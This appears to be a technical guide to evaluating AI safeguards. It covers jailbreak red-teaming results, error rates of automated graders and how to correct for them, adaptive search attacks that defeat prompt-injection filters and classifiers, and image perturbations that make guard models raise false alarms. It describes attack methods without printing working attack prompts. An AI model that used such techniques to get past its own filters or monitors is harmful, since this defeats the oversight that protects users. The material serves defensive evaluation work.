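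Testing every safeguard at once is often impractical, so the AI Security Institute describes testing components separately and then combining the results. Multiplying the components' miss rates can make the system look much safer than it is, because an attacker will look for inputs that defeat all of them. Suppose an input filter misses 10% of a set of attacks and an output filter misses 20% of the same attacks. If the misses are independent, 2% of the attacks get past both filters. If the output filter misses every attack that the input filter misses, 10% do.

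Component tests can also miss faults in the connections between components. Cunningham and colleagues found during development and red teaming that infrastructure bugs can create effective jailbreaks even when the classifier works well, so they recommend testing the system from end to end. When an attack fails in an end-to-end test, however, the evaluator may not know which component stopped it, or whether the others would have.

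Some systems check an answer while the model is still writing it and may stop it partway. The evaluator must decide how to score answers that the user has partly read. In one set of tests, Cunningham and colleagues judged the harmfulness of the complete answer but counted the attack as stopped if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point. They acknowledge that this may underestimate the attack success rate, since the user could have seen something harmful before the flag.

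### How the cut-off changes the headline

Cunningham and colleagues asked red-teamers to find a single jailbreak that would work on eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each question, they used answers from models without safeguards to write a rubric listing the key information. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many of the rubric's criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards.

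They then reported jailbreaks at two cut-offs. A jailbreak was a "high-risk vulnerability" if it produced harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions, and universal if it did so for all eight. The table shows how many of each the red-teamers found in four versions of Anthropic's safeguards.

| System | Red-teaming queries | More than five of eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
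| Single classifier for whole exchanges | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Cascade with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

The test of the two-stage cascade can accurately be reported as finding "no universal jailbreak" or "five high-risk vulnerabilities", depending on the cut-off. The cut-off also affects the comparison with the single exchange classifier. At more than five questions, both systems had about 0.009 finds per thousand queries. At all eight, the cascade appears better, but only because it had no finds and the classifier had one, which could easily be chance. Cunningham and colleagues report that expert red-teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. They also replaced four of the eight questions before testing the two cascades, so part of any difference from the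 earlier systems may come from the questions.

An evaluator might instead require success on over 75% of the questions in one domain. With eight questions, this is stricter than requiring success on more than five, because six of eight is exactly 75% and would not pass. Suppose a jailbreak has an 80% chance of getting a sufficiently detailed answer to each question, independently of the others. In one round of eight questions, it has an 80% chance of succeeding on more than five, a 50% chance of succeeding on over 75%, and a 17% chance of succeeding on all eight.

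A percentage can also refer to the detail in each answer instead of the number of questions answered. Cunningham and colleagues paid a bonus for answers with at least 75% of the detail of an unguarded model's answer. The AI Security Institute describes a strong universal jailbreak as one that lets the attacker extract forbidden information about as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would give it. The institute says it has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. This is consistent with Anthropic's zeros, because the testers, the questions and the definition were different.

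A cut-off relative to an unguarded model also becomes harder to meet as models improve. If the cut-off is half the detail in the unguarded model's answer, an answer with 45% of an excellent model's detail fails, but it may be more useful to an attacker than a passing answer with 60% of a weak model's detail. Evaluators can avoid much of this problem by publishing how many questions each jailbreak got answered and in how much detail, so that readers can apply their own cut-off.

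### How often graders are wrong

A red-teaming programme can produce hundreds of thousands of answers, too many for people to read, so the grader is usually a language model. Developers of these graders often report high agreement with human judgments. But attacks produce unusual answers, and a grader that does well on ordinary answers may do badly on these.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested this with 6,642 human-verified labels. The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. People rated the answers from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The researchers compared four automated graders with the human ratings on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, where guessing would be right half the time. HarmBench's own grader was right as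 little as 45% of the time on one combination of attack and model, and 58% on another. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and the grader JailJudge scored between 0.48 and 0.64 on one model's answers, depending on the attack, so adjusting its threshold could not have fixed the problem.

These results are worse than an evaluator should expect across all answers, because the researchers sent human labellers only the answers that another automated grader, StrongREJECT, had already classified as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to grade. StrongREJECT had misgraded all the harmless answers that remained, so other graders were likely to misgrade them too. The audit shows that graders do badly on answers that look like successful attacks, which are the answers that determine the attack success rate.

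The audit is less clear about how often StrongREJECT was right. It gives counts of 1,437 harmful answers and 5,205 harmless ones, so only 22% of the supposed successes were real, but it prints the two percentages the other way round. It also reports fewer answers at higher harm ratings, which fits the counts better than the percentages.

When an attack makes many attempts, even a small rate of grading errors can greatly inflate its measured success rate. One attack in the audit sampled up to 10,000 answers per request and kept whichever the grader considered most harmful. Suppose the model never gives a harmful answer, but the grader mistakes one harmless answer in 10,000 for a harmful one. If the errors are independent, the attack will appear to succeed on 63% of requests with 10,000 samples each. In an example from the audit, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers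 corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

Adding more graders does not reliably solve the problem, because on some requests the graders in the audit agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. The researchers got better results by collecting several supposed successes for each request. If only 20% of supposed successes are real, any one of them is probably false, but a set of ten contains at least one real success 89% of the time, assuming they are independent. The researchers also selected the 41 requests on which graders were most accurate, but this raised average accuracy only to 70%, and it risks dropping subtler harms from the test because they are difficult to grade.

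Graders can also miss real successes. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 model answers, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, news and stories. A person then labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the originals at least 99% of the time, so the changes of style had hardly affected whether the answers were harmful. The table shows the share of harmful answers that each grader called safe.

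| Grader | Original answers | Rewritten as stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% |

HarmBench's false negative rate rose by 24 percentage points, which is 12 more misses among only 50 harmful answers. The change for Llama Guard 3 was a single answer. Many jailbreaks ask for fiction or role-play, and if this changes the style of the answers, a grader that is less accurate on that style may record a successful attack as a failure.

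Eiras and colleagues also tested graders on answers altered to fool them without removing the harmful content. WildGuard, which had been the most accurate of the four graders on the original answers, classified every harmful answer as safe in two of the three tests. A grader is itself a classifier, and an evaluator can't infer its worst-case performance from its accuracy on ordinary answers.

The graders named here all date from 2024, so their error rates may not apply to a grader built on a current model. Those error rates are still a reason for the evaluator to have people check a sample of the grader's decisions in every test. The sample should include cases the grader marked as failures, because checking only the marked successes, as Nasr and colleagues did, does not find successes the grader missed.

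### Correcting the attack success rate

An evaluator who knows how often the grader is wrong can correct the result. Precision is the share of the grader's supposed successes that are real, and recall is the share of real successes that the grader finds. Suppose that the grader reports success on 30% of 1,000 attempts, with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.8. Of the 300 supposed successes, 180 are real. Those 180 are only 80% of all the real successes, so there must be 225. The true attack success rate per attempt is therefore

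$$30\% \times \frac{0.6}{0.8} = 22.5\%.$$

*A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies by precision alone, which would give 18% here. Its researchers couldn't correct for recall because they had no human labels for answers that StrongREJECT graded as safe. Without that correction, the result is too low whenever the grader misses real successes, which makes the defence look better than it is.

To estimate recall, the evaluator has to label some of the supposed failures. In the example, the 700 supposed failures contain 45 real successes, so a random sample of 100 would include about six. If the evaluator found six, the 95% confidence interval for the share of supposed failures that are real successes would run from about 2% to 13%. Even if the 180 confirmed successes were certain, the true attack success rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 27%. Labelling more of the supposed failures would narrow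 the range.

The evaluator should not reuse the same precision for another defence, because precision depends on how common real successes are and falls when the defence improves. In the example, the grader wrongly counted 120 of the 775 unsuccessful attempts as successes, a false positive rate of 15.5%. Suppose the operator installs a defence that reduces the true attack success rate to 2%, and the grader's recall and false positive rate stay the same. The grader will count about 16.8% of attempts as successes, nearly all of them wrongly. Correcting this with the old precision of 0.6 gives 12.6%, more than six times the true rate.

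A different formula avoids this problem. If $r$ is the reported success rate, $s$ the grader's recall and $f$ its false positive rate, the true rate is

$$\frac{r - f}{s - f}.$$

This gives 22.5% for the old defence and 2% for the new one. The correction assumes $s$ and $f$ are the same for both defences, which may be false if the new defence changes the style of the answers. When the true rate is low, a small error in $f$ has a large effect on the corrected rate. If the evaluator had estimated the false positive rate at 14% instead of 15.5%, the corrected rate for the new defence would be about 4%. At such low rates, it is safer to have people read every supposed success.

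Each formula corrects a success rate per attempt. If a test instead reports the share of requests on which at least one of many attempts succeeded, a single false positive from the grader is enough to count a request as a failure of the defence. The evaluator should therefore check that each request counted this way had at least one real success.

### Whether a successful answer is any good

Even a grader that always agreed with the human labels could overstate the danger. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the labellers judged whether the model was trying to comply, so they could label instructions as harmful even if the instructions would not work. The AI Security Institute warns that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because compliance does not show whether the information is accurate or usable by a novice.

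A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse. Some jailbreaks have the model read and write in code, or spread a request across a long text, so the model has to do more than answer the question. Cunningham and colleagues tested two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without an attack, 32.3% under the first attack and 49% under the second. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing.

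In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic found much smaller losses in newer models. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and tested the jailbroken models on five sets of harmless science questions, most of them about biology. They tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. The weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score. Claude Opus 4.6, at maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%.

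Differences in the models and attacks can explain most of the disagreement. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 used ciphers, and Zhu and colleagues found that the stronger models could decode some that Haiku 4.5 could not. Performance losses also varied widely between jailbreaks. Cunningham and colleagues had already seen this in their two attacks and warned that attackers could probably find others that reduced performance less. Zhu and colleagues tested one, an automated attack called Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which lowered the score of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by only 2%. In a test with 25 harmful biology prompts, it got 92–100% of exchanges past the latest classifier on the three models that Anthropic protects with these classifiers. Searching for prompts that the classifier scored as less harmful did not make the answers worse.

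This result matters more to a defender than the average across all 28 jailbreaks, because most of the 28 do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers and an attacker can choose the one that degrades the answers least. More capable models don't seem to be much harder to jailbreak, and they may be more useful to the attacker afterwards. In data from a public red-teaming competition, the AI Security Institute found almost no correlation between a model's GPQA score and its robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$).

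Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that losses could still be larger on some tasks. Across all the models, jailbreaks reduced scores by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond, which requires the most reasoning of the five sets, and by 12.0% on a set that mainly tests recall of biology. In a preliminary experiment, a version of Opus 4.6 that Anthropic had trained without refusals carried out a longer task, and a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40%. All of these tests used harmless tasks as a stand-in for harmful ones, and all the models were Claude models.

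An evaluator should therefore measure the loss for the particular model, jailbreak and kind of task rather than assume one. One way is to apply the jailbreak to harmless questions with known answers in the same subject, then compare the score with the same model's score without the jailbreak. For tasks with no single correct answer, the evaluator can use a rubric, but an answer may then earn points for mentioning a step even if the details are wrong. When the AI Security Institute scores laboratory instructions written by AI models, it has some of them tested in a laboratory to check that the scores reflect whether the instructions work.

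## Generating inputs meant to defeat the system

Once the attacker, the failure and the grader are defined, the evaluator needs attacks to run. These can come from a static test set, an automated search or a human red team. A static test set is a fixed collection of attacks written without reference to the system being tested. In an automated search, a program generates attacks and uses the system's responses to improve them. A human red team is a group of people who attack the system on the evaluator's behalf. Both programs and people can carry out adaptive attacks, which are designed or adjusted to defeat the particular system being tested.

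| | Static test set | Automated search | Human red team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | A list of attacks and a grader | Many queries, a way to score failed attempts, and someone to fit the search to the defence | Skilled people, an interface, weeks of time and often prize money |
| Tends to find | Weaknesses to known attacks | Failures that take dozens or hundreds of tries | New kinds of attack |
| Tends to miss | New attacks and attacks fitted to the system | Attacks that its scoring method does not reward | Areas that nobody thinks to try |
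| Can be repeated | Exactly | Yes, but results vary between runs | Only roughly |
| When to choose it | After every update, to check that nothing has got worse | Before launch and regularly afterwards | Before launch, when the system is new or a failure would be serious |

### What a static set can establish

A static set of prompts gives every system the same test. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, says standard prompts and shared grading rules are valuable because they provide a stable reference across systems and releases. An earlier version of the benchmark tested each system with and without jailbreaks, because a system may reliably refuse plain harmful requests but comply when someone disguises them.

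A fixed set of attacks also helps a team that updates its filter every month. If last month's version caught 950 of 1,000 attacks and this month's catches 900 of the same attacks, the filter has become worse at stopping them. If the team had instead used new attacks from an automated search or a round of red teaming, the drop could also mean that the attackers had improved.

A poor result on a static set is strong evidence of weakness. Young tested guardrail models on a set of prompts that included jailbreaks that had circulated in 2022 and 2023. Developers had had about two years to address these jailbreaks, but the models, taken together, still let through about 46% of them.

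A good result is much weaker evidence than a bad one, because the developers may have trained the filter on the same attacks. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guard model that caught 99.9% of the attacks in a Russian prompt-injection set. Its developers disclose that part of the set was in the training data, and they advise against treating the figure as an independent estimate. They also rescored the model on several sets after removing the items that overlapped with the training data. The largest change was on S-Eval, where the share of attacks caught fell from 80.6% to 78.4%.

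That small fall is only partly reassuring. The developers had to remove an entire category of S-Eval, about a tenth of the set, and the model had caught 99.6% of the attacks in it. Those attacks may have been easy even for a model that hadn't seen them, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from removing examples the model had trained on. Removing exact overlaps also leaves in any attacks that closely resemble training examples. Outside evaluators usually can't remove even the exact overlaps, because few companies publish their training data. Writing new attacks and keeping them private avoids the problem, but the set is still static if nobody adjusts the attacks to the filter.

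### How an adaptive attack works

Nasr and colleagues describe a loop that most successful attacks on language models share. The attacker proposes an input, tests it on the system, scores how close the result came to the goal, and uses the score to revise the input. The loop runs until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out. A person typing into a chat window follows the same loop as an automated attack, but makes far fewer attempts and thinks more between them.

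An attacker who can see a filter's scores can do better than guessing. Suppose the filter blocks everything that scores above 0.80, and the attacker's first attempt scores 0.95. One small change lowers the score to 0.91 and another raises it to 0.97, so the attacker keeps the first change and builds on it. An attacker who sees only decisions learns that the filter blocked all three attempts, and has no reason to prefer any of them.

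Nasr and colleagues had a separate language model rate each attempt in their search from 1 to 10 and comment on it, because with only a verdict of success or failure, the search would have been close to random guessing. When they attacked filters, they also passed the filter's confidence score to the search. These choices gave the search more access than an ordinary user of a chat assistant would have.

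Knowing how the defence works also helps the attacker. One defence in their study, MELON, runs the AI assistant a second time without the user's request and compares its actions in the two runs. On one model, the search succeeded against MELON in 76% of scenarios without using any information about the defence, and in 95% when the researchers simulated an attacker who had read the MELON paper and its code. If an evaluator keeps the design secret from the testers, the results may therefore overstate how well the system will resist attacks once the design leaks.

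A program can also learn to score well without achieving the real goal. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the attacking model learned to repeat a phrase many times, which earned a high score because language models tend to echo repeated text. The high score gave the researchers no information about the defence. They recommend using scoring methods that closely track real success, and reading a sample of the attacks as well as monitoring the score.

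### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr and colleagues applied this loop to 12 published defences, choosing the kind of attack they thought most likely to work against each. Some defences failed far more often than they had in earlier tests. The developers of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions hidden in its data, had reported an attack success rate of 2% on a static benchmark, but the adaptive search reached 96%. Against Spotlighting, which marks the text the model should trust, the benchmark's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

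Four of the 12 were filters that look for prompt injections. The researchers tested them in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates a workplace where an AI assistant handles messages, files and travel bookings, and an attacker plants instructions in the material it reads. They compared one fixed attack from the benchmark with a search of up to 800 tries per scenario. The table shows the share of scenarios in which each attack got the assistant, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to carry out the attacker's task. The last column gives the assistant's score on its ordinary tasks.

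| Filter | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% |

The researchers ran the fixed attack themselves, so that column does not show the filter developers' published figures. The fixed attack used a single template, while the search could try hundreds of inputs, so some of the gap comes from the extra attempts. But the search rarely needed all its attempts, and when it succeeded against a filter on this assistant, it typically took 21 to 46.

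The static test correctly identified the best filter but greatly overstated the level of protection. PIGuard stopped every fixed attack and also did best against the search, which still beat it in 71% of scenarios. However, the assistant completed barely half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard as without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that PIGuard would stay this resistant if it were tuned to an acceptable false positive rate. They write that all the filters substantially reduced the assistant's usefulness, but the loss with PromptGuard was only two percentage points on this model.

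With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini as the assistant, the static test could not show whether the filters helped, because the fixed attack succeeded in 0% of scenarios both with and without them. A developer who tested only the filtered system could have concluded that the filter blocked every attack. The adaptive search succeeded in 75% of scenarios without a filter and in 49% to 81% with one. An evaluator should therefore run a static set on the unprotected system and check that some of the attacks work before using the set to judge a filter.

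The 81% was for Protect AI, which seems to have made GPT-5 Mini easier to attack. That is hard to believe. The researchers excluded some scenarios for this filter, and they note that results vary a lot between runs of the search. A six-point difference between two single runs is too small to rank filters by, so an evaluator who needs a ranking should repeat the search several times on each filter.

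### Known jailbreaks against content filters

A study published two months later seems to point the other way. In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ten published jailbreak methods on up to seven language models, using 417 harmful requests. Most earlier studies had tested such methods on a model alone. Xin and colleagues added six filters, most of which checked both the prompt and the answer, and concluded that at least one filter could detect nearly all the jailbreaks. They think earlier work may have overestimated how well these attacks work in practice.

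Counting an attack as caught if "at least one filter" flags it can overstate the protection an operator would get, because an operator can't choose the right filter for each attack after seeing it. An earlier version of PromptGuard than the one Nasr and colleagues attacked caught nearly every jailbreak in most of the tests. But it also flagged all 417 harmless prompts that the researchers had written to match the harmful ones, so its catches don't show that it could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

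The results for OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, better support the study's conclusion. It let through no more than 9% of the jailbreak prompts for any combination of attack and target model, and flagged 14% of the harmless prompts. The harmless prompts were close to harmful ones, such as a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has evolved, so 14% is not an estimate of the rate on ordinary traffic. Meta's LlamaGuard flagged only 6% of the harmless prompts, but let through between 0% and 48% of the jailbreak prompts, depending on the attack and the target model. The shares let through include prompts that the target model then refused, so the share that produced harmful answers would be lower. At the reported price of just under one cent per exchange, using o3 on a service with 10 million exchanges a day would cost about $96,000 a day.

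All seven language models are from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates are out of date. The most important change in attacks since then is that some, such as the Boundary Point Jailbreaking that Zhu and colleagues tested, now search for prompts that get past classifiers.

Both studies can be right because they tested different things. Most of the ten jailbreaks were developed to make a language model comply, with no filter in place, so their inventors had no reason to make the prompts look harmless to one. Xin and colleagues note that filters can often block existing jailbreaks, especially those not explicitly designed to bypass them. The methods that disguised their purpose more thoroughly worked better against some of the filters.

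The two results can differ widely for the same filter. Suppose a harmful request has 10,000 possible rewordings, 100 of them make the model comply, and the filter catches 98 of those 100. Someone who designs an attack on the model alone stops at the first rewording that works. When an evaluator later adds that rewording to a static set, the filter has a 98% chance of catching it. An attacker who faces the model and the filter together keeps trying until they find one of the two working rewordings that the filter misses. Given enough tries, this attacker always succeeds, even though the filter stops 98% of the known attacks.

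The filter in this example still makes the attacker work harder. Someone who draws rewordings at random needs 100 draws on average to find one that beats the model, and 5,000 to find one that beats both the model and the filter. A search guided by the filter's scores would need far fewer. Nasr and colleagues similarly call real filters useful, though limited, because they block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

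An operator who mainly expects users to paste in jailbreaks from the internet can learn a good deal from a test like Xin and colleagues', provided that the attacks are recent and the false positive rate is reported with the result. An operator who expects attackers to study the system needs a test in which the testers study it too.

### People and programs as attackers

It is harder now than in 2025 to decide whether a person or a program should write inputs meant to defeat a system. Nasr and colleagues ran a red-teaming competition alongside their automated attacks, with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the assistant's reasoning and actions, but didn't know whether a defence was in place. Of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded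 in 69%.

That comparison favours the people, because a scenario counted as a human success if any participant succeeded, while the search had one run per scenario. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, which beat the other two. The rest of the human advantage came from having many people try.

More recent evidence favours programs. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to attack other models and compared it with human red-teamers on prompt-injection scenarios that were not in its training. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the people in 13%. These are OpenAI's figures for its own attacker and its own target, and the comparison depends heavily on how many people took part, how long they spent and whether one person's success was enough to count for the whole group. Still, the gap is so large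 that the 2025 result no longer supports a general rule that people attack better.

A similar pattern appears in an older and much larger dataset, though it is harder to interpret. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on Crucible, a public platform of hacking challenges run by their company, Dreadnode. Most of the attempts date from 2024, so the targets were older models. Users solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they automated at least part of the work, and 47.6% of the time when they worked by hand.

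Users chose their own method. People who know how to automate an attack are probably better attackers in general, and they are more likely to persist. The researchers also initially classed any session with ten or fewer requests as manual and any with more than 1,000 as automated, so someone who gave up after five tries counted as a manual failure. For both reasons, the 21.8-point difference overstates what automation would add for the same person, perhaps by a lot. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, manual solvers were about five times as fast as automated ones.

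Those data also show that human testers can vary widely. About 41% of the users never solved a challenge, while one user made 37,698 attempts, or 18% of the total. Another group of the same size with one more or one fewer exceptional member could produce a very different result. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) adds that manual testing takes extensive planning and skilled professionals, and may be inconsistent or miss some kinds of attack.

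Competitions turn up valuable attacks, but the share of submissions that succeed is a poor measure of the defence, because it also depends on what participants choose to submit. In Nasr and colleagues' challenge for PromptGuard, submissions succeeded more often with the filter than without it on five of the six models. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate was 23.8% with the filter and 9.3% without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The prizes rewarded the shortest successful attack, so participants had a reason to keep submitting variations on attacks that already worked, and different people may have concentrated on different challenges.

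The usual argument for having people write attacks is that they find new kinds. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) still calls manual red teaming critical for this, and cites Anthropic's description of red teaming as a qualitative approach that can precede automated, quantitative tests. Programs have begun to find some new kinds of attack too. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company uses to test the agent in its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. According to TechInformed, the attacker uncovered a new class of prompt injections, and OpenAI updated the agent in response.

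For most evaluators, these sources work best in sequence. People first spend a limited time looking for untried approaches, and a program then explores variations on what they find. Separately, how much the result depends on random variation or on expert guidance in building the attacks affects the resources an attacker needs. The team can save successful attacks in a private static set and rerun it after every update.

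A team that also trains its defences on those attacks has to keep some of them back for testing. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that it continuously trains new versions of its agent against its best automated attacker, prioritising attacks that currently succeed. This is a sensible way to improve a system, but afterwards the same attacks show only whether the system has learned them. Nasr and colleagues found that new attacks defeated MetaSecAlign and similar defences almost every time, even though their developers had trained them on examples of attacks. An automated attacker that has trained together with the defence may share its blind spots, so an outside team or a different program should attack the system as well.

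### Harmless inputs altered to trigger alarms

All these tests look for harmful inputs that a filter misses. An attacker may also want harmless inputs that the filter blocks. A competitor could use such inputs to make a service unreliable, or someone could use them to overwhelm reviewers with false alarms.

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, tested four guard models that check images together with the user's text. They took 100 everyday pictures from each of two public collections and searched for small pixel changes that would make a guard model flag the pictures. In their scenario, the attacker posts the altered pictures online, and other people download and use them in ordinary requests. The attacker can't know what text will accompany a picture, so the changes have to work with whatever the user writes.

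For Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision, the false positive rate rose from 0% on the original pictures to between 77% and 84% on the altered ones. That range covers both collections, two limits on how much a picture could be changed, and two kinds of user request that the researchers had not used in the search. The same method produced rates between 65% and 86% on the other three guard models.

The 0% is partly a result of selection. Shi and colleagues kept only pictures that Llama Guard 3 Vision had classified as safe, and replaced any request that set off a guard model when paired with an unaltered picture. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how often the model flags ordinary images. The rise is still real, because the pictures before and after differ only in the alterations.

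The attack also required full access to the guard model's internals. Pictures altered to trigger one guard model triggered the others less than 4% of the time. Anyone can download Llama Guard 3 Vision, so an operator who uses it unchanged is exposed to this attack. An operator with a private guard model is much safer from pictures made using a different model, though Shi and colleagues' results do not rule out an attacker finding effective pictures using only the private model's scores or decisions. Routine image processing gave limited protection. For pictures with the smaller alterations, compression reduced the false positive rate from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing reduced it to 61.4%.

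A low false positive rate on natural data does not reveal this weakness, because pictures with these changes almost never occur among those people take and upload. Two guard models could each flag 0.05% of ordinary pictures, yet an attacker who altered those pictures could make one model flag 80% of them and the other almost none. As with missed attacks, a search gives only a lower bound on the share of harmless pictures that an attacker could turn into false alarms.

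A modest number of altered pictures would be enough to disrupt a review team. On the service with 10 million exchanges and 5,000 flags a day, if one exchange in a thousand included an altered picture and the guard model flagged 80% of those, it would produce another 8,000 flags a day. At 240 flags per reviewer, the operator would need 34 reviewers in addition to the original 21. The operator would see the flag rate rise only after the pictures had spread, and reviewers couldn't tell from the pictures themselves why the model had flagged them.

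To test for this before launch, the evaluator can run the same loop with the goal reversed, starting from harmless inputs and scoring each attempt by how close it comes to being flagged. The evaluator should report the result alongside the natural false positive rate, as a separate figure. The test should be repeated whenever the operator lowers the threshold to catch more attacks, because a lower threshold also brings harmless inputs closer to being flagged.

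Shi and colleagues could also choose which violation the classifier reported. When they targeted violent crime, Llama Guard 3 Vision gave that label to about 80% of the altered pictures, and the rate was about the same when they targeted sex-related crime. An operator who automatically suspends accounts for such violations could suspend people who had only downloaded an altered picture of a landscape.

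## Checking that the attack was strong enough

An attack can fail because the system is robust or because the attack was weak, so the evaluator also has to test the attack. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) compares testing a defence to proving a theorem. Calling a system robust means claiming that no permitted attack can succeed, and it is as easy to overestimate robustness as to write a wrong proof.

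Between 2017 and 2020, researchers who built defences for image classifiers repeatedly made this mistake, and each time other researchers worked out what had gone wrong. The classifiers are long out of date, but the mistakes are still instructive. In all of this work, the attacker makes small changes to a picture's pixels so that the classifier misclassifies it.

### Ten detectors of altered images

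By 2017, several research groups were trying to detect and reject altered images instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. They began with an attacker who does not know the detector exists, which should be the easiest case for the defender. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. One detector had caught 99% of images altered by simple attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, and it also flagged 28% of unaltered images.

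They then adapted the attack to each detector and got past all ten. Five of the detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as handwritten digits.

The detector that was hardest to defeat switches off random parts of the network, classifies the picture repeatedly, and flags it if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first attacked it by searching for altered images that minimized a single score combining the classifier and the detector. This had worked on other detectors, but this one still caught 60% of the altered images. If they had stopped there, they could have reported that it catches most attacks, even by someone who knows exactly how it works. They looked into why the search had failed and found that parts of the combined score varied too widely in size for the search to balance them. They rewrote the score, and the new attack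 succeeded 98% of the time. The detector did force the attack on colour photographs to make changes about five times as large as before, but people still could not see them.

### Defences that hid the gradient

Most strong attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, taking many small steps in the direction that increases the classifier's error. If a defence makes the gradient useless, these attacks stop making progress, even though images that fool the classifier still exist.

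Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The developers claimed these defences withstood attackers with full access. Seven of the nine relied on hiding the gradient. Some hid it with a step such as rounding, which has no usable gradient, and others with randomness or very long chains of computation. Athalye and colleagues approximated the missing gradients or averaged over the randomness, and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

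One of these defences turned the brightness of each pixel into a row of ones and zeros, called a thermometer code. A slight change in brightness usually leaves the row as it was, so the attacker can't use the gradient to tell how to change the image. The developers also trained their model on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, and reported 80% accuracy against an attacker with full access. They also reported that accuracy fell to 67% on images made to fool a different model, which requires no access to the defended one. An attacker with full access could have used those same images, so the full-access attack can't have been working properly. The attack by Athalye and colleagues cut accuracy to 30%, compared with 47% for a model with adversarial training and no thermometer code.

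Two years later, nearly all developers of new defences were testing them against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. A common fault in the developers' own tests was to reuse an attack that had defeated an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

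The most extreme case was a network designed to have a gradient that was useless to attackers. It kept only the largest values in each layer, so a tiny change to the picture could switch many values on or off. Its developers reported 50% accuracy under attacks of only 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near the picture at each step. This smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

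### AutoAttack

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack to see how far an evaluator could get without tailoring attacks to each defence. It runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every classifier. Three follow gradients in different ways, and the fourth makes random changes and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error. A picture counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds.

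The battery of attacks was run on 49 published models whose answers involve no randomness. In 48 cases, the measured accuracy was lower than the developers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in 8. In the remaining case, it was within 0.03 points of the result from an attack that needed much more computation. The variety of attacks mattered a great deal. One model kept 89% accuracy against the first attack but had 0% against two of the others, so a tester who used only the first would have thought the model excellent.

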